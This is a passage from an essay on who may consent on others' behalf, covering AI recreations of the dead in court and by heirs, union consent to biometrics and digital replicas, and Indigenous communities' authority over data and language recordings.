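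Wales had a right to speak. Arizona lets victims give impact statements in any digital format, the family's lawyer told the Associated Press in a story carried by The Copper Courier. Wales wanted the maximum sentence herself. But she explains in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) that she did not script her brother asking for a particular sentence or forgiving Horcasitas, because she didn't know what he would have said.

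The judge read more into the statement than she had written. He said "I loved that AI" and praised Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas". He also remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence, as though Pelkey himself had chosen not to. He then imposed the maximum, ten and a half years, when prosecutors had asked for nine.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The state had argued that the AI video of Pelkey was reliable because he and his sister were close and because it matched a statement he had written. The judges answered that the video came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister" and erased "the interpretive distance" between her belief and his own voice. They held that no disclaimer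 could cure the AI figure's claim to be a true representation of him.

The family respects the ruling, and Wales says she will read the same words herself at the new hearing. That seems the right remedy, because a judge can then weigh them as advice from someone who knew Pelkey, whereas a replica makes them sound like his own testimony. Judges may miss that difference even when warned. The video opened by announcing what it was, and this judge still attributed the forgiveness to Pelkey.

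The ruling concerns sentencing, where a defendant's liberty is at stake, and doesn't stop anyone from making such a video for a funeral. But the court's reasoning also bears on consent. Asking the copy can't tell a family whether a dead man would have liked being copied, because its answer depends on the material and wording they chose.

### People with no estate, and heirs who disagree

Pelkey was not famous, and neither are most of the people whom relatives now recreate. Startups build simulations from emails, photographs and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. New York's statute would not help most of those people, because their likenesses had no commercial value. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a right over their likeness that passes by will or, without one, to the relatives who are next in line under inheritance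 law. That ranking can be as crude as the one for medical decisions.

Some people die with nobody to decide for them. If a Californian dies with no will and no close family, the right over their likeness ends and anyone may use it. Hollywood performers are partly protected because their contract lets the union answer when a producer can't find a dead actor's representative. The legal scholar Victoria Haneman has proposed a limited right for estates to have a dead person's data deleted. This would help people who considered the problem before they died, but only if somebody is left to exercise the right.

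Heirs may disagree with each other. Martin Luther King's estate refused to let Sora depict him, yet in 2018 it approved a Super Bowl advert that set one of his sermons to pictures of pickup trucks. King warned in the same sermon against advertisers who talk people into buying cars. His daughter Bernice said at the time that she had not approved the advert. Four years earlier the estate, which her two brothers then controlled, had sued her for their father's Bible and Nobel medal, which they wanted to sell. A majority of the heirs can give a company valid permission, but that permission shows only what the majority wanted.

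A single film can also involve several estates. One startup wants to use AI to recreate the lost scenes of Orson Welles's *The Magnificent Ambersons*. Its founder admits that it was "a total mistake" not to approach the Welles estate before announcing the plan, according to *Okay, I'm slightly less mad about that 'Magnificent Ambersons' AI project*. Welles's daughter Beatrice is still sceptical but has warmed to the project. The daughter of Anne Baxter, who acted in the film, has not warmed to it, and Beatrice Welles can't consent on her behalf.

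When close relatives disagree and the dead person left no instructions, the refusal should normally prevail. A producer can still make the replica later if the family agrees, but nobody can recall a video once it has spread. This rule would occasionally let one bitter sibling block a tribute that the dead person would have loved. It should not apply to satire, history or criticism, which need no relative's permission. Nor should it stop a widower from talking in private to a chatbot made from his wife's messages to him, unless she had told him not to.

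## When can a union consent for workers?

Most of the people a union represents could consent for themselves. An employer could ask a warehouse worker directly about a fingerprint scanner, since she has capacity, understands what the scanner does and is at work every day. But once she and her colleagues have a union, US law largely prevents the employer from making a separate deal with her over working conditions, and the union's answer may count as hers even if she voted against it.

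### Why a contract binds the workers who opposed it

Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a union chosen by most workers in a unit represents every worker in it, including non-members. Lawyers call this exclusive representation. A unit is a set of jobs whose workers bargain together, such as all the driving jobs at one depot. In *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944), a manufacturer had signed one-year contracts with most of its employees individually. It argued that it did not have to bargain with their new union about anything in the contracts until the contracts expired. The Supreme Court ruled that the individual contracts could not limit or delay collective bargaining.

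The rule exists to stop an employer from buying off the few workers it most fears losing, leaving the others with little bargaining power. Verdict's *Illinois High Court Holds State Privacy Act Claims Are Preempted* (2023), a legal commentary, adds that employees who choose a union "have essentially agreed" to have it as their only bargaining agent. That claim is fair for workers who voted for the union, but weak for those who voted against it and weaker for someone hired five years later who never voted. Federal law doesn't require a union to hold a vote on a contract, and when one does, non-members usually can't take part. An unhappy worker can campaign for new leaders, petition for an election to remove the union, or quit.

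A union's authority over a worker comes from a statute and majority support, and depends little on her own agreement. Majority rule is easy to defend for a shift pattern, because a factory can run only one at a time and some workers will have to accept a pattern they opposed. It is harder to defend for a fingerprint or a voice, because an employer can record one worker without recording her colleagues.

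In return for this power, the union owes every worker in the unit a duty of fair representation. The Supreme Court announced this duty in *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), where a union that refused to admit Black firemen had negotiated a contract to push them out of their jobs. In *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967) the court held that a union breaches the duty if its conduct is arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith. This standard gives unions wide discretion. A union that accepts fingerprint clocks in return for a pay rise has probably met its duty to a worker who would have preferred neither, whereas a surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

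A union's authority is also limited in scope. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, called mandatory subjects, but need not bargain over other matters. SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen and radio performers, tells its members in *FAQs on AI* that AI involves both kinds of subject and that the line between them is unclear. Courts are wary when a union seems to have bargained away a right that a statute gives to individuals. In *Wright v. Universal Maritime* (1998), an employer argued that the union's contract required a docker to arbitrate his disability claim. The Supreme Court let him sue because the contract's general arbitration clause was not a "clear and unmistakable" waiver of his right to go to court.

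### The Illinois fingerprint cases

Under Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, before a company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of the hand or face, it must disclose in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and get a signed release. According to the American Bar Association's *BIPA and Collective Bargaining Agreements*, either the person or their "legally authorized representative" may receive the notice and sign the release. Employers argued that a union can be such a representative.

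Southwest and United Airlines had their workers clock in and out by fingerprint. Workers sued, and the airlines replied that the unions had consented. In *Miller v. Southwest Airlines Co* (Justia, 2019), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that a judge could not settle that dispute. The court reasoned that airline unions are their workers' exclusive bargaining agents, and that whether a union has agreed to something under its contract is a question for an adjustment board, the arbitration panel that federal law provides for airlines and railways.

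The Seventh Circuit extended this to other private employers in *Fernandez v. Kerry, Inc.* (2021). Five former employees said Kerry had required fingerprints for clocking in since 2011 without their consent. Kerry pointed to the management-rights clause in its union contract, a general provision that reserves certain decisions to the employer. The court held that when an employer plausibly contends that a union consented, individual workers cannot sue, because only an arbitrator may decide whether the union did. The court did not itself find that the union had consented.

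The five workers then asked the court to send them to arbitration. It refused, partly because they had not asked the trial judge. Their lawyer also conceded that the contracts did not let workers demand arbitration if the union was content without it, and the union had not requested it. The court noted that the workers could have accused the union of breaching its duty of fair representation but had not. As a result, neither a judge nor an arbitrator had decided whether anybody had consented to the fingerprinting.

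William Walton, a campus safety employee at Roosevelt University in Chicago, sued in state court after the university made him register the geometry of his hand for a time clock. He said that nobody had asked for his written consent or told him what the scan was for and how long the university would keep it. The National Law Review's *Biometric Claims by Workers Covered by Collective Bargaining Agreements Are Preempted* (2023) describes the rulings of three courts. The trial judge let the case proceed because workers have rights under the privacy act whether or not they have a union contract. The appeals court held that federal labour law preempted the claim, and in March 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously agreed. It said that federal courts' decisions on the issue were reasonable and that following them would keep federal labour law uniform.

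Roosevelt's contract did not mention biometric information, according to Justia's *Walton v. Roosevelt University*. The university relied on a clause giving the employer "the exclusive right to direct the employees", as quoted in Verdict. Here too, the court decided only who should answer the question. The appeals court had stressed that Walton and his colleagues could still pursue their rights through the contract's grievance procedure. The Kerry workers' experience shows that such a procedure can be of little use if the union controls it and isn't interested in pursuing the claim.

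There is a reasonable case for these rulings. The act allows a representative to sign, unions commonly bargain over timekeeping, and arbitrators' job is to interpret labour contracts. The act also gives non-union workers little choice, since it lets an employer make signing the release a condition of the job, while a union can at least bargain over the terms.

But a union's authority to consent is weak evidence that it did. The act requires a written purpose and a storage period, and a clause about directing employees contains neither. An arbitrator might well reject the employer's reading of the clause, if a case ever reached arbitration. Verdict doubts that most state privacy and employment laws let a union waive an individual's statutory rights at all, and says that *Walton* seems to conflict with a 1988 Supreme Court decision that allowed a union worker to sue under state law. The National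 Law Review advises employers to word their management-rights clauses so that biometric claims go to arbitration one worker at a time.

The same reasoning could easily reach AI. In *Miller*, the Seventh Circuit listed the storage of biometric data and the use of outside vendors among the topics for unions and management to settle. A call centre that keeps its workers' voiceprints could argue that its management-rights clause covers software that checks who is on the line. It would have more trouble arguing that the right to direct employees includes a right to sell their voices to a developer of synthetic speech, since the sale has little to do with directing their work.

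### Actors, who consent one at a time

Verdict points out that unions in entertainment and sport, by contrast, negotiate minimum terms and leave each performer free to ask for more. SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 performers and broadcasters, applied this approach to digital replicas in its 2023 contract with the film and television studios, which followed a long strike. In June 2026 members ratified a successor that runs until June 2030, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out its AI terms. The table combines the two contracts to show who decides what.

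| What the studio wants to do | What the performer decides | What the union does |
|---|---|---|
| Use a living performer's replica in new scenes | Agrees or refuses, after reading a description of the use | Sets minimum terms and takes breaches to arbitration |
| Use a replica to dub a performance into another language | Agrees or refuses, for films that start shooting from July 2027 | Won this right in 2026, having accepted dubbing without consent in 2023 |
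| Use a replica of a dead performer who left no valid consent | Nothing | Answers if the studio cannot find the performer's representative |
| Cast a synthetic performer, who resembles no identifiable person | Nothing | Receives notice, bargains, and can seek damages |
| License finished performances to an outside AI developer for training | Nothing | Receives notice and can ask for a meeting |

For replicas of living performers, the contract comes close to two-level consent, a rule that both the group and the individual must agree. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) requires a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use, and the performer must sign or initial the consent separately. According to the union's FAQ, a producer may still refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a scan, so consent can be a condition of getting a job. But when a studio hires a performer,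 it normally can't ask for consent to use the replica in another film, which generally keeps it from making the job depend on agreeing to unlimited future copying.

Under the contract, a studio needs no consent for changes that leave a performance substantially as "scripted, performed and/or recorded." A producer could have exploited this by rewriting a scene after the shoot and pointing to the new script. The 2026 deal prevents this by counting only a script that the performer received on or before the last day of filming the scene. The 2023 contract limits the remedy for a breach to money, so an actor who wins at arbitration gets paid but can't make the studio remove the scene.

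The 2026 contract also has a specific clause on fingerprints, which Roosevelt University's contract lacked. Producers may not use performers' fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for anything unrelated to the film, except security devices such as door locks. Performers also have a protection that Character.AI's users lacked. If a studio sells a replica, it stays responsible for honouring the contract's protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts those protections in writing.

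During strikes, the group's interests now seem to take priority over the individual performer's choice. According to the union's FAQ, the 2023 contract let a studio keep using a replica during a strike if the performer had agreed beforehand. The 2026 deal bars studios from using a replica during a strike wherever the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work. An actor who is willing to let her replica keep working apparently can't make that choice. This restricts her, but it is hard to see how a strike could work if studios could collect permissions beforehand and keep filming.

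### When the union answers for the dead

State laws on replicas of the dead usually let heirs consent, and the studio contract also puts heirs before the union. Consent that a performer gave while alive continues after her death unless she limited it. If there is no such consent, the producer must ask whoever legally holds her rights, and can ask the union instead only if that person "cannot be identified or located".

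The clause does not say how the union should decide. According to the FAQ, the union would first make sure that the producer had exhausted all reasonable ways of finding a representative. It also expected to set up a system through which members could leave instructions. This would put the union in a much stronger position, because it could pass on a member's wishes instead of guessing at them. Without instructions, the union still has its own interests, but these are not evidence of what the dead actor wanted. It has a reason to refuse because a dead star's replica may take a role from a living member, and a reason to agree because payments for some replicas bring contributions to the members' pension and health plans.

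Living performers who can't be found get less protection in advertising. SAG-AFTRA (2025) agreed with advertisers that a producer who can't find a performer to renew a commercial must notify the union. If the union can't find the performer within 30 days either, the producer may renew at the old rate. Nobody has to consider whether the performer would have agreed, though the stakes are lower because the performer did make the original commercial. For public-service advertisements, the same contract reverses the order of consent. A producer must get the union's consent before asking a performer to waive extra pay, presumably because it is awkward for a performer to ask a charity for the money.

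### Performers who don't exist, and films that already do

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks like a real actor but not like any particular one. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress who caused an uproar in 2025. If a producer creates a synthetic performer by typing in a real actor's name and asking for her nose, and the nose is recognisable, the 2023 contract requires that actor's consent. Otherwise there is no particular actor to ask. Performers as a group lose the roles that synthetic performers fill, so it makes sense for the union to decide whether to consent.

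The union cannot veto synthetic performers, however. In the 2026 deal, the studios agreed to use one in a human role only if it adds "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a replica of one. They must notify the union and bargain. If the two sides can't agree, the union may go to arbitration and seek damages that can exceed what a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios had refused a "Tilly Tax", under which they would have paid into a fund what a union member would have earned for the role. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the uncertainty is itself a deterrent. It may deter a studio that has booked its sets and can't spare the month he expects the process to take, but it will deter less once arbitrators have ruled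 a few times and studios know what they accept.

The union has the least power over AI training. If a studio is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated developer for training a commercial, public-facing AI system, it must notify the union and, on request, meet to discuss the licence, including pay, "if any". The clause gives neither the union nor the performers a right to refuse. It also doesn't cover studios that train their own models, a gap the children's privacy rule shares. In its 2023 FAQ, the union said that it could not get a ban on training while courts were still deciding whether it needs consent, and that studios own the footage. Advertisers conceded more in 2025, when, according to SAG-AFTRA, they agreed not to train AI on performers' data without consent.

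### How much a ratification vote shows

In June 2026, 91.42% of voting SAG-AFTRA members approved their film and television contract, but only 19.25% of ballots were returned, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 17.6% of eligible members therefore voted yes, fewer than 2% voted no, and about four in five did not vote.

This is weak evidence of enthusiasm and no evidence of discontent. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) describes negotiations without drama in which a strike never seemed likely, and people who expect a contract to pass have little reason to vote. At meetings in 2025, members had also proposed what the union should ask for. Lopsided results are normal for this union. Members approved the 2025 commercials contracts by 96.90% to 3.10% (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), and *SAG-AFTRA Members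 Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports that more than 94% of voters backed the television animation contracts in October 2026.

Low turnout matters more for clauses that take effect without each member's consent. A member who ignored the ballot can still refuse when a studio asks to make a replica of her, so the union has settled little on her behalf. But nobody will ask her about training licences, so the ballot, which had a turnout of 17.6%, was the closest she came to having a say.

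### The Replica Studios dispute

In January 2024 SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Replica Studios, a company that made AI voices for video games. Performers could let Replica build a digital copy of their voice, which game studios could license. The union said that "affected members" of its voiceover community had approved the deal. Many voice actors said they had not heard of this approval. Fox Business' *Video game voice actors furious over SAG-AFTRA union's AI licensing deal* reports that prominent voice actors felt "blindsided", including Steve Blum, whose voice is in more than 300 games. The Outerhaven quotes the voice actor Veronica Taylor, who asked how the agreement had passed "without notice or vote".

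The union's procedures did not require a vote. According to NAVA's *Replica Studios AMA with Zeke Alton* (2024), a set of slides from an association of voice actors, an industry-wide contract starts with member meetings and goes through a negotiating committee and the union's board before the members vote on it. For a deal with a single employer, staff negotiate on the basis of existing contracts, and the board or its executive committee approves the result. The union can still choose to hold a full referendum on such a deal, as it did for its Netflix contract.

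The terms were rather protective. Actors could choose whether to take part, and those who did could agree to the development of a voice model for one year at a time and to its use in released games one project at a time. Replica had to describe the game, the size of the role, and whether the copy would swear, appear in sexual scenes or endorse a candidate. If any of this changed, it had to ask again. It also needed consent before building a model from old recordings.

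On a narrow view, the complaint was mistaken, because the union had only set conditions under which each actor could consent, and had not consented for any of them. But a voice actor who refuses still has to compete with copies of her colleagues' voices, and the union's approval made those copies easier for game studios to buy. Refusing keeps her own voice from being copied, but it does not protect her work. Taylor asked in the same post why a game couldn't use the actual actor. The answer affects all voice actors, which is a good reason to put the question to them as a group. Game performers later went on strike over AI, and in July 2025 the union's members ratified a new video game agreement. Its most notable changes concern AI, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*.

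### German works councils

German workers can be represented by a works council as well as a union. Staff in any workplace with at least five permanent employees may elect one, and everyone below senior management may vote, whether or not they belong to a union. The council cannot call a strike, but the Works Constitution Act gives it a share in certain decisions, including the introduction of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read this to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the provision covers much workplace software.

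An employer may not switch on such a system until the council agrees. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The council can therefore delay the system and win conditions, but its refusal isn't final. Any agreement between the employer and the council binds the whole workforce. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been entitled to call in an expert at the employer's expense, which few American union branches could count on.

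A works council's power over workplace software depends on whether the employer can use the software to monitor staff. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts, and the company had no access to what they typed, so it could not monitor them through ChatGPT.

A German works agreement sets rules for what the employer may do, but it doesn't count as each worker's consent. European data-protection law treats employees' consent to their employer with caution, because employees can seldom refuse freely. In December 2024 the European Court of Justice held that the rules in a works agreement must meet the general requirements of data-protection law and that judges may check whether they do.

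An employee brought the case in his own name after his company tested a cloud-based personnel system with real staff data in 2017. The agreement with the works council allowed the company to send its parent firm details such as names and work telephone numbers, but the company also sent salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. In 2025 the Federal Labour Court ruled that the company had gone beyond what the agreement allowed, and the employee received €200. The five former Kerry workers, by contrast, never got a ruling on what their union had agreed to.

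## Who speaks for an Indigenous people or another community?

A works council speaks for staff whose data the employer already holds. Research on an Indigenous people can also affect members who supplied no data, because the researchers publish conclusions about the people as a whole. Some Indigenous peoples have governments that can agree to such research or refuse it, but many other communities have nobody with that authority.

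### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 600 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had studied the Havasupai since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, though he didn't rule it out, and she began preparing a grant application on schizophrenia almost immediately, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008).

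*Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* reports that the tribal council authorised a study of diabetes in May 1990. Researchers then took blood from more than 200 people. The consent form described a study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the researchers talked to the donors only about diabetes. Credo and Ingram (2021) report in *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* that all the donors signed the form, but *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* reports that the researchers did not seek written consent.

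Markow soon concluded that genes did not explain the diabetes. Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the blood, which contributed to at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers. Some were about schizophrenia or inbreeding, and others argued that the ancestors of Native Americans had migrated from Asia. The Havasupai believe that they originated in the Grand Canyon. *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* (Usborne, 2010) reports that this belief underlies their sovereignty and their claim to be the canyon's guardians.

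Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe who had given blood, attended a student's dissertation defence in March 2003 and asked what permission the donors had given. The student answered equivocally. Two months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation.

The tribe sued for itself and as *parens patriae*, meaning as a government acting for its people, and offered to settle for $50 million. Tilousi and 51 other members sued separately. A federal court dismissed the claims the tribe had brought on its members' behalf but let it pursue others, such as fraud and breach of fiduciary duty. A state judge then threw out both lawsuits because the letters announcing them had not justified the sums demanded. The appeals court revived them in 2008, and the university settled in April 2010. It paid $700,000 to 41 members, returned the remaining blood, and agreed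 to help raise money for scholarships, a school and a clinic.

No court decided whether the donors' consent covered the later studies. Markow told *Nature* that the plaintiffs "would have lost had it gone to trial". Mello and Wolf point out in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (2010) that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent to storing samples for future research.

### A harm that the donors could not consent to

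The donors complained that researchers had gone beyond what the donors agreed to, as the diabetes researcher does in DeGrazia and Millum's example. A consent form that named the diseases the researchers meant to study, and asked separately about ancestry, could have prevented this. Even the university's vague form doesn't seem to cover ancient migration, since migration is not a disorder.

A better consent form would not have addressed the tribe's own complaint. Even if every donor had read a full description of the migration study and gladly signed, scientists would still have used Havasupai blood to contradict the whole people's account of its origins, including some 400 Havasupai who never gave blood. A paper on inbreeding can also embarrass a donor's cousins as much as the donor. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (2016) lists "group harm" among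 the injuries that the lawsuits alleged.

Removing the donors' names does not prevent this kind of harm, because a study can stigmatise everyone in a group if the samples still carry the group's name. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that US regulators treat research on samples without personal identifiers as outside the rules on human subjects.

This does not mean that a people may veto any research that contradicts its beliefs. Churches have no veto over historians, and a scholar who used stone tools as evidence for the same migration would not need the tribe's permission. The Havasupai had a stronger claim because their council's permission, like a donor's, was limited in scope. The researchers had asked the council for permission, received it for one purpose, and then used the blood for others.

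### OCAP, CARE and the UN declaration

First Nations, the largest group of Indigenous peoples in Canada, use four principles, known as OCAP, to govern information about their communities. *Ownership* means that the community owns this information collectively. *Control* means that the community controls every stage of a project, from the choice of question to publication. *Access* means that the community has a right to see its data, wherever it is. *Possession* means that the community physically keeps the data, which makes the other principles easier to enforce.

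The Havasupai case shows why possession matters. The university kept the vials in its freezer, and in 2004 the tribe was still complaining that the university had not disclosed where all the blood was or what researchers had done with it. In a health study in Manitoba, Canada, by contrast, each community agreed through a formal resolution of its band council, after its members had met the project team. According to *Decolonizing health in Canada*, a First Nations research committee and the university's board both reviewed the ethics of the study.

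The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 for Indigenous peoples everywhere. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote the principles partly in response to the open-data movement, under whose FAIR principles researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A recording of an elder's stories could meet all the FAIR principles and earn money for a software company while the elder's community got nothing. Applying CARE means asking who benefits from the recording and who decided to share it.

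The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, uses the phrase "free, prior and informed consent". "Prior" means that the request must come before the decision, while the people can still change or stop the project. Under Article 19, states are to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "through their own representative institutions" to obtain this consent before adopting laws that may affect them. Article 11 calls for redress when someone has taken their cultural or intellectual property without this consent.

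An Indigenous people's consent belongs to the people as a whole. *Consultation, Consent, and the Silencing of Indigenous Communities* infers that it requires "group speech", an answer from the community itself. A mining company therefore does not obtain this consent by collecting signatures from a hundred villagers one by one, or by counting attendance at its public meeting as agreement.

Lawyers dispute whether the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives them a veto. Its articles on forced relocation and hazardous waste forbid states to act without consent, but Article 19 can be read as requiring only a sincere attempt to get it. The declaration is not a treaty, and its duties fall mainly on states, so an AI developer that promises to respect it is usually making a voluntary commitment.

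AI has recently drawn more attention to these rights. In July 2026, Gabay's *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands* described the pressure that the industry's demand for land, energy and water puts on Indigenous territory. Permission to train a model on a people's language does not include permission to build a data centre on its land, even if the same company wants both. In September 2026, Park's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* called for rules that put Indigenous peoples at the centre of the AI ecosystem.

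The same month, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group, held a meeting in New York on Indigenous languages and AI. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that the meeting backed "data commons", through which communities would set the conditions for using their linguistic and cultural data. Communities would then go from being included in AI systems to making decisions about those systems. Data commons still don't settle who acts for the community, and neither do OCAP or CARE.

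### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. It dates from 1990 and belongs collectively to five Māori *iwi*, or tribes, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers of *te reo Māori*, the Māori language. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* explains that transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so Te Hiku worked with a local technology company, Dragonfly Data Science, to build Kaituhi, a program that transcribes them automatically.

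Large technology companies then tried to buy the rights, and Te Hiku refused. Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* quotes Te Hiku's Peter-Lucas Jones, who recalled that the authorities had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation and said that now "they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

Te Hiku's licence relies on the Māori idea of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A guardian, or *kaitiaki*, looks after something for the people it belongs to and cannot simply sell it. Te Hiku Media's terms for Kaituhi leave guardianship of the software with Te Hiku, and guardianship of any uploaded recording with whoever uploaded it. They forbid using Kaituhi to build Māori data sets or language models. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku's article about its own work, connects guardianship with data sovereignty and *mana motuhake*, roughly self-determination.

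The guardian in this arrangement is more like a trustee of a dead person's wishes than an owner. Other holders of recordings have set similar limits. When RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, shared old recordings with Te Hiku in 2024, it prohibited financial gain from them and any reuse beyond what the two had agreed. It supplied only unrestricted material that it had already broadcast. The two organisations also planned to check how well the resulting tools handled dialects and old names.

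Te Hiku clearly has authority to refuse access to its own archive, because five iwi own the organisation and it holds the recordings. Its authority over the rest of the language is much weaker. In 2018 Lionbridge, a multinational translation company, offered to pay people who speak te reo to help develop speech recognition. 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* (2018) reports that Te Hiku argued Māori should lead such work. But each speaker had the authority to consent to the use of her own voice, and a company may need only a small share of a language's speakers to build a model of it.

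Te Hiku's licence binds only people who use its software, so a developer can train on Māori speech from other sources without seeing the licence. Te Hiku's page on *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to its criticism of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recogniser, as "another case study in Colonisation". Voice actors faced a similar problem with Replica Studios, since an actor's refusal protected her voice but not her work.

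Giving the group a veto over individual speakers would be a harsh remedy, because it would let an organisation forbid a Māori student to take paid work reading sentences aloud in her own language. The case for collective consent is much stronger for an archive, where many speakers recorded their stories for radio long before anyone could have told them about AI. For new recordings, a developer could let each speaker decide for herself and still consult Māori institutions about what it will build, who will own it and what Māori will pay to use it.

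Some Māori doubt that outsiders are the main problem. Karaitiana Taiuru writes on his blog that Māori are "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising the language, and cites an online dictionary that charges its users. He complains that nobody speaks up until a Māori-owned business is under threat. Te Hiku has an interest of its own, since its tools compete with Lionbridge's, though it partly answers the charge by giving Māori developers free access. A proxy with a competing product can still be right to refuse consent, but its refusal is weaker evidence of what the people as a whole want.

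### Councils, elders and spokespeople

An elected tribal government has the clearest claim to speak for an Indigenous people, because the people can vote it out and its decisions bind them on many other matters. Credo and Ingram, two Navajo scientists, describe working with a small tribe on environmental contamination. Credo spent months writing to and meeting with the tribal administrator before the council considered the project. The council asked about data ownership and privacy, approved the work, and appointed six members to report back to it every month.

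Members may still want more than the council's approval. The Navajo Nation has long had a moratorium on genetic research. *Perspectives on Genetic Research* surveyed Navajo community members, who thought that cultural leaders and local bodies should be consulted before the government lifted the moratorium. Credo and Ingram consulted a local body for their soil research in a large tribe. They presented the project at a monthly community meeting, and the community council approved it before anyone took a sample.

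In other places, elders are the right people to approach. *Socially responsible genetic research with descendants of the First Australians* advises geneticists to begin with the elders or local leaders of the community they want to study. It describes asking national Aboriginal leaders to act as go-betweens as neither appropriate nor fair. A famous national figure is easier for a company to find, but may have no more authority over a particular community's stories than any other outsider.

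A leader's approval can also put pressure on members. In north-west Cameroon, researchers first seek permission from the *fon*, a traditional ruler whom people regard as the embodiment of their ancestors. In the study *Perceptions of consent, permission structures and approaches to the community*, a scientist who had worked there said that people tend to accept when their leaders ask them to take part. Their trust may be reasonable, but two-level consent works only if a villager can refuse without offending the fon. It would help if researchers never told him who declined.

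When a community is divided, approval from one side can do harm. *Community engagement and ethical global health research* describes villages along the Thai-Myanmar border that have a history of conflict with the government. Permission from the government or from one faction made it harder to recruit people there, because villagers suspected the researchers of taking sides.

A tribal government may also have little contact with members who live elsewhere. In *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms*, Baysa, Lopez and Fred describe an urban Indigenous organisation that governs data according to Indigenous values. Such an organisation can reasonably decide how to handle the records it collects in the city, but serving members of a people doesn't give it the authority to license that people's traditional songs.

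Many people who speak for a community hold no office in it. The philosopher Wendy Salkin (2021) calls them informal political representatives in *Democracy within, justice without*. Her main example is Booker T. Washington, the Black American educator, who in an 1895 speech in Atlanta pledged his race's "patient, sympathetic help" to white Southerners. No Black electorate had chosen him, but on Salkin's account he became a representative because his audiences treated him as one. Even W. E. B. Du Bois, one of his fiercest critics, called him the recognised spokesman of ten million people.

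Salkin's account resembles Rehfeld's view that a representative is anyone whom the relevant audience accepts as one. But Salkin also asks when an audience *may* accept someone as a representative and what the representative may then do. In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin argues that the audience needs good reason to think the person knows enough about the group, is willing to speak for it, and has or would have its authorisation. She also thinks there may be a presumption against relying on the person, which the audience must rebut. Representatives of marginalised groups have duties in return, including consulting the people they speak for and tolerating their dissent.

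Salkin argues that only a representative whom a group has authorised can make concessions on its behalf. Booker T. Washington could tell white Southerners what he thought Black Americans wanted, but he could not give up their claims to equality. Likewise, unauthorised spokespeople may advise a developer about a community's wishes and object to the developer's plans, but they cannot give permission on the community's behalf.

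Salkin argues that an audience can make someone a group's representative by inviting them to stand in for the group. The organisers of a conference on Indigenous AI therefore create spokespeople when they draw up the guest list, even if none of the guests wanted the role. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop at the Indigenous Tech Summit by Amber Craig, a Māori technologist who argues that Māori data should stay in Māori hands. A company could learn a lot from Craig's argument, but even if she had argued the opposite, the company would still have needed permission from the people who hold the data.

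### Communities that can only be consulted

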